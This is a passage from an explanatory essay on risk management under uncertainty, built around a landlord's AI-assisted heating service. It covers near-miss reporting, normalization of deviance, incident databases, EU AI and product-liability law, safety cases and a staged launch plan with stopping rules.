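People won't report near misses if they expect punishment. In American aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential reports and focuses on what caused an incident instead of who was to blame. If the landlord introduced a similar system and reports rose from five a year to twenty, the service might be no more dangerous than before, since caretakers might just be more willing to report problems. Managers should therefore not set a target for fewer reports.

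Investigators also need to guard against hindsight bias. Suppose a caretaker ignored a low-temperature alarm at 3 a.m. and the tenant ended up in hospital. The alarm looks like an obvious warning afterwards, but if the caretaker had received 20 such alarms that month and 19 were caused by open windows, ignoring this one was an understandable mistake. An investigator who writes "failed to respond" will probably recommend retraining, while one who looks at all 20 alarms is more likely to recommend reducing the false ones.

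The investigator can start by reconstructing what each person could see at each moment, before considering what turned out to be true. It also helps to give colleagues the same information without the outcome and ask what they would have done. If most of them would also have ignored the alarm, replacing the caretaker who ignored it won't prevent the next accident.

### Gradual drift towards danger

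People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, concluded that NASA had gradually come to accept this damage because the shuttle kept returning safely, a process she called "the normalization of deviance". The managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

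*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Jens Rasmussen, 1997) argues that everyday practice tends to move towards the edge of what is safe, because managers look for ways to save money and workers look for ways to save effort. People usually can't see where that edge is. Extra safeguards can make it harder to see, because breaking one has no immediate effect while the others still work.

The landlord's low-temperature alarm could drift in this way. Suppose it is originally set to sound at 16°C. After complaints about false alarms, a manager lowers the threshold to 15°C, and nobody is harmed that winter. The next year the manager lowers it to 14°C, then to 12°C. Each change from the previous setting is small, and each winter without harm seems to justify the next change. But by the rule of three, even three such winters are weak evidence of safety, especially if they were mild.

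Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process. They examine *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing had expanded the power of a flight-control program in several steps and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone had judged each step acceptable. From these cases they draw four causes of drift: commercial pressure, false confidence from past success, organisational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act, and regulators who become too close to the industry.

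They see all four in AI development. For example, a company may treat a model's uneventful release as evidence that its successor will also be safe, even though the successor can do more. They also point to safety researchers who resigned publicly.

This argument rests on three case studies, all of which ended in disaster. Many organisations probably face the same pressures without a disaster, so the cases can't show how often drift leads to one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and say "consistency is not proof". The resignations and rewritten safety policies they cite could also come from companies that are learning.

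Barkett and colleagues suggest that looking at what prompts each policy change can partly show whether a company is learning or drifting. A company that is learning would change its rules after it gets new safety information, while one that is drifting would tend to relax them after a competitor acts. As far as they know, nobody has yet made this comparison across the companies' policies.

The landlord can apply a similar test to the alarm by checking what prompted the reduction in its threshold to 14°C. The change may be sensible if doctors had advised that this was safe for the tenants concerned, but someone should reconsider it if the reason was the overtime bill. Staff could also count temporary exceptions more than a month old, such as disabled alarms and valves left under manual control, because these show drift before anyone is harmed.

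### Incident databases and duties to report

One landlord's records cover only one estate, so assessors also look at accidents elsewhere. Most events in the AI Incident Database, which includes the beds that overheated during the AWS outage, come from press reports. Assessors can use such a database to find kinds of failure that have happened and check whether the hazard analysis includes them.

An incident database can't show how often a failure happens. Suppose it lists 20 incidents with one thermostat and five with another. If the first is in 10 million homes and the second in 1 million, the first has fewer reported incidents per home. The comparison also depends on how many incidents went unreported, and owners of a famous brand may find it easier to interest a journalist. Editors may also count differently, with one recording a cloud outage as a single incident and another recording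 an incident for each affected product.

The Good-Turing estimate is particularly unreliable on incident databases drawn from news reports. Journalists prefer new stories, so they may never report the tenth identical failure. Common kinds of failure can then appear in the database only once, which makes the estimated chance of a new kind of failure too high.

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps. Two European Union laws apply to suppliers that sell there:

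- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers of connected products have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users, so the landlord should hear about an attack on the gateways.
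- Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A separate duty will cover high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of heating. The main rules for those systems have not yet started to apply, so for now the landlord shouldn't count on receiving reports through them.

Neither law is designed to collect the near misses that matter most here. The clash between the two heating rules was not a security incident, and under the AI Act an incident is serious only if it has caused harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. If the neighbour arrived in time, no supplier would have to report anything. The landlord would need to ask for such reports in its contracts with the valve manufacturer and the forecasting team, and offer to share its own records in return.

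## Deciding whether to deploy when some risks are unknown

The landlord now has a dependency map, a hazard analysis, a safer design and some test results. These make an unforeseen problem less likely but can't rule one out, so the landlord has to decide whether to launch while some risks are still unknown. Keeping the old radiator thermostats is risky too, because nobody at the office would know that a valve had stuck until the tenant complained.

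### Spending in proportion to the risk

British law requires employers to reduce risks to staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, a company may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Supporters say this rule favours safety without requiring unlimited spending.

Suppose the landlord values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use. Keeping every flat above 16°C costs £9,000 a winter. If this reduces the chance of a death by 1 in 100, the reduction is worth £20,000, so the landlord must pay for it. Dividing the estate into 20 zones might cost £100,000 a winter for the same reduction. That is five times the benefit, and the law sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate.

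The main objection to the rule is that it includes only risks that somebody has estimated. The zones would also limit the spread of faults that nobody has thought of, but the landlord has no figure for that benefit and will probably count it as zero. The rule therefore tends to undervalue measures that work whatever the cause of a fault.

### Refusing some risks outright

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails if an action could cause ruin, meaning harm that is both systemic and irreversible. Small chances of ruin add up when an action is repeated, so a 1 in 10,000 chance each time becomes a 63% chance over 10,000 repetitions and a 99% chance over 50,000. They treat ruin as infinitely harmful, so no finite benefit can outweigh it, and they want whoever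 proposes such an action to show that it is safe.

They apply this only to ruin and leave local, recoverable harm to ordinary risk management. They also think analysts can tell which kind of harm is possible from how far it could spread through a system, without predicting the specific accident. This makes the idea useful for unknown risks, because a dependency map shows how far harm could spread even if nobody knows how it would start.

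A heating failure could do irreversible harm by killing a tenant, but the harm would stay within the estate. Taleb and colleagues would therefore treat precaution as one consideration among several.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, had already criticized a broader version of the principle, under which regulators must act even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He objected that it "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing creates risks too. For example, a landlord who used this principle to refuse every new system would also have to refuse the old thermostats, since keeping them carries risks as well.

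The narrower version avoids most of this objection because it applies to so few decisions, but not all of it. For example, banning a genetically modified crop might have a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophic famine. If any chance of ruin is enough to forbid an action, the rule could forbid both growing the crop and banning it. People therefore have to decide which threats are plausible enough to count, which brings back some of the judgement about probability that the rule was meant to avoid.

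A related rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls this generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. His later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, notes that a society trying to eliminate every possible catastrophe could spend everything on the first one and have nothing left for dangers that are 90% likely. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst outcome means giving up little. The decision about the empty-flats rule fits these conditions, because the rule saves little and could do serious harm.

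Perrow sorted technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how costly the alternatives were. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerate but improve others, including chemical plants and aviation. Taleb and colleagues disagree about nuclear power because they consider its possible harm comparatively limited and well understood, but they want severe limits on genetically modified organisms.

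Critics usually object that Perrow's sorting is too coarse, because engineers can build the same technology in safer or more dangerous ways. The landlord can instead sort individual functions, abandoning the rule about empty flats, restricting the assistant to small changes, and tolerating the forecasting model as long as the gateways enforce a minimum temperature.

### Looking for a choice that is rarely terrible

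Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making for people who can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, often thousands in a computer model. They look for the conditions in which an option fails, then improve the option or choose one that works acceptably in most futures.

Here is a small version for the landlord's first winter. The figures are invented, are in thousands of pounds, and include gas savings and a value for harm to tenants.

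| Option | Mild winter, no hidden fault | Hard winter, no hidden fault | Hidden fault in a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in all 2,000 flats | +200 | +300 | −2,000 |
| Launch in stages | +60 | +100 | −100 |
| Keep the old thermostats | 0 | −50 | 0 |

Under maximin, the best choice is to keep the old thermostats, whose worst result is a loss of £50,000. But in a hard winter without a hidden fault, they do £350,000 worse than a full launch, a gap analysts call "regret". The largest regret is £2 million for a full launch and £200,000 for a staged one, so the staged launch is best for somebody who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible.

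The landlord can also work out which probabilities would change the decision. If mild and hard winters are equally likely, a staged launch has the best average result when the chance of a hidden fault is between about 8% and 51%. Few people would confidently put that chance below 8% for a service that has never run through a winter.

These results depend on the figures and on the futures in the table. If a hidden fault would cost £500,000 in a full launch instead of £2 million, the full launch would be best whenever the chance of such a fault was below about 30%. The last column also groups all hidden faults together as if they were similar. A fault that showed burglars which tenants were away would need its own column, which could be added only if someone had thought of that fault.

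### Known and unknown scenarios

Engineers who work on automated driving have a standard for dangers that arise when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases such as a camera that works perfectly but whose software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, which also suit the heating service:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
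|---|---|---|
| Known | A tenant asks for 21°C and gets it | A sensor battery dies during a frost |
| Unknown | A harmless combination that nobody has considered | The clash between the two heating rules, before anyone compared them |

Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where people may use the vehicle. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, randomly chosen tests and long periods of realistic driving. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptably low.

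Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios, so the evidence about them is indirect. Suppose the landlord's staff find eight new hazardous scenarios in the first month of a trial, three in the second and none in the third. The decline is encouraging if the third month was January and the staff were searching just as hard, but it means little if the third month was May. A steady rate of three a month would suggest that many remain. An update can also make a familiar scenario hazardous again, so the search has to continue after launch.

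ISO 21448 leaves developers to set and justify their own target for acceptable risk. A company can therefore follow the whole process and still choose a target that is too lenient, or test in conditions that are too easy.

### Safety cases and how to spot a hollow one

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. Koopman, the self-driving expert who commented on the San Francisco blackout, led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of topics that developers must address or give a reason for leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark.

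UL 4600 also requires developers to keep the case up to date. They attach measurements to particular claims, and if a measurement shows that a claim is false, they have to correct the system or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. The heating service's case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway takes over within 30 minutes of losing contact | Monthly disconnection tests in every building | One gateway still following an old target after 31 minutes |
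| The assistant can't set an occupied flat below 16°C | A search of every permitted command, plus tests on real gateways | One gateway that accepts such a target |
| Staff respond to a cold flat within an hour | Unannounced alarms by day and night | One alarm without a response after 60 minutes |
| New kinds of serious problem are becoming rare | A log that covers at least ten freezing nights | Two new kinds in a month |

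Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The contractor presented its work on the case as complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

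A reviewer with a day to spare can do several things to find out whether a case is hollow:

- Pick a claim and ask what result would make its authors withdraw it. "The assistant is reliable" has no obvious answer.
- Ask what the team changed because of the analysis. If nothing changed, somebody probably wrote the case after finishing the design.
- Trace one piece of evidence back to the original test record, and check the software version and the weather.
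- Look for failed tests and unanswered questions, since a real project has some of both.
- Ask an engineer outside the project to write the best argument that the system is unsafe, then see whether the case answers it.

These checks can reveal that nobody looked for a danger, but not which danger they would have found.

### What European Union law leaves uncovered

The landlord in our example is British, but suppose the same service ran in the EU in December 2026. Three laws deal with parts of the problem.

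Under the AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must identify and analyse the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks of using them as intended. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and any further risks that appear in data collected after sale. The duty therefore covers an unforeseeable risk only once it appears in that data.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of heating, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Lawyers could still argue over whether a model that sets targets in one landlord's flats is a safety component.

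The Act has separate rules for "systemic risk" from the most powerful general-purpose models. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) object that the Act's definition of this risk also relies on actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, and so largely ignores how unpredictably failures spread between connected systems. Hacker and colleagues add that the rules focus on the most advanced models and may miss smaller ones embedded in critical infrastructure. The landlord's forecasting model would be one of these smaller models.

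The AI Act also places most duties on the provider of each AI system. In the open-door example, the forecasting team would have to consider its own model, but the valve's rule isn't AI, and no company clearly has a duty to study the two together.

The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation after an accident. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured tenant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product caused the harm. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it when the tenant shows that it is likely.

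A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect. This defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, so a company can't rely on it just because its own staff hadn't noticed the problem. Member states may remove the defence for some products. It would probably fail for the two heating rules, since comparing them would have revealed the clash. The valve manufacturer might reply that it had no access to the other company's rule, and it is hard to say how a court would respond.

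The directive deals with combinations of products better than the AI Act does. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect, and if several companies are liable, the tenant can claim the full amount from any of them. But the tenant's claim still requires at least one defective product. If the valve and the forecasting software are each as safe as people are entitled to expect, the tenant may have to argue that the assembled heating service is the defective product. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who make a product for their own use, so the landlord could be the defendant.

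The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to the EU's financial sector since January 2025. It lets European supervisors inspect technology companies they designate as critical to banks and insurers, and recommend changes. In November 2025 they designated 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to stop using a service.

This is the only one of the three laws aimed directly at dependence on a few cloud providers. A landlord might benefit if supervisors persuaded AWS to fix a weakness that affected all its customers. But the supervisors' job is to protect the financial system, so they have no reason to ask whether a cloud outage would leave tenants cold, or how a valve's rule interacts with a forecast.

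All three laws leave the landlord with the same practical problem, which is that somebody has to be responsible for the combination. The landlord should take on that job unless a contract gives it to another company.

### The landlord's decision

The landlord should launch in stages. The possible harm is serious but limited to the estate, the old thermostats have their own risks, and a staged launch does reasonably well in every future in the table. This recommendation holds only if the gateways can keep flats safe by themselves. If they can't, halting the service could be as dangerous as letting it run.

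| Stage | Flats under the new system | What must be true before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| October | None. The model calculates targets, but the old thermostats control the heat | Staff can compare the two |
| First winter | 100, without frail tenants | The 18°C fallback and the 16°C minimum have passed tests in each flat, and the two clashing rules are gone |
| Early in the second winter | 500, including frail tenants, who get a daily phone call | The first stage included at least ten freezing nights, and staff can explain every cold flat |
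| Later in the second winter | 2,000 | The 500 flats have been through a hard frost, and extra staff are on call |

A good first winter would, on its own, be weak evidence that the system is safe. Even if none of the 100 flats got dangerously cold in 90 days, the upper bound on the risk would still allow two dangerously cold flats every three days across the whole estate. Because frail tenants are left out, the first winter would also provide no evidence about visits from carers or returns from hospital.

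The size of each stage should therefore depend on how many flats staff could deal with if the system failed in all of them on the same night. At 15 minutes per flat, the six caretakers would need just over four hours to visit 100 flats. If nine in ten tenants can turn the valve's knob themselves, a stage of 500 flats would leave 50 to visit, which would take about two hours. A stage of 2,000 would leave 200, which would take more than eight hours, or less than three with twelve extra people on call.

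The landlord should write the stopping rules before launch, when nobody is tired or worried about losing money.

| What happens | What staff do |
|---|---|
| An occupied flat stays below 16°C for two hours | Visit it immediately, and add no more flats until they know the cause |
| Two flats have the same unexplained fault in a day | Return every flat in the launch to its gateway's thermostat |
| Temperature readings stop arriving for an hour | Check that the gateways have taken over, starting with frail tenants |
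| A supplier changes the assistant or the forecasting model | Try the new version in 100 flats before using it in the rest |

The launch plan should name one person, such as the head of repairs, who can halt the service without anyone else's approval, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Neither should earn a bonus for saving gas or launching on time. Restarting the service should require agreement from a second person, who works outside the project.

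Stopping the service should be easier than restarting it, because a false alarm costs little. If the service saves £200,000 over a 150-day winter, a three-day halt costs about £4,000. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the halt is worthwhile when it has at least a 1 in 500 chance of preventing one. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that regulators can be right to act on incomplete evidence where harm spreads quickly, because the damage from delay can multiply while the burden of acting early often grows only steadily.

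The head of repairs should also practise halting the system during the first stage, one building at a time, and find out how long it takes, because the valves' 60% limit may leave some flats short of heat on a very cold night.

Permission to run the service should expire every September. Someone must then justify running it for another winter, using the records from the previous winter.
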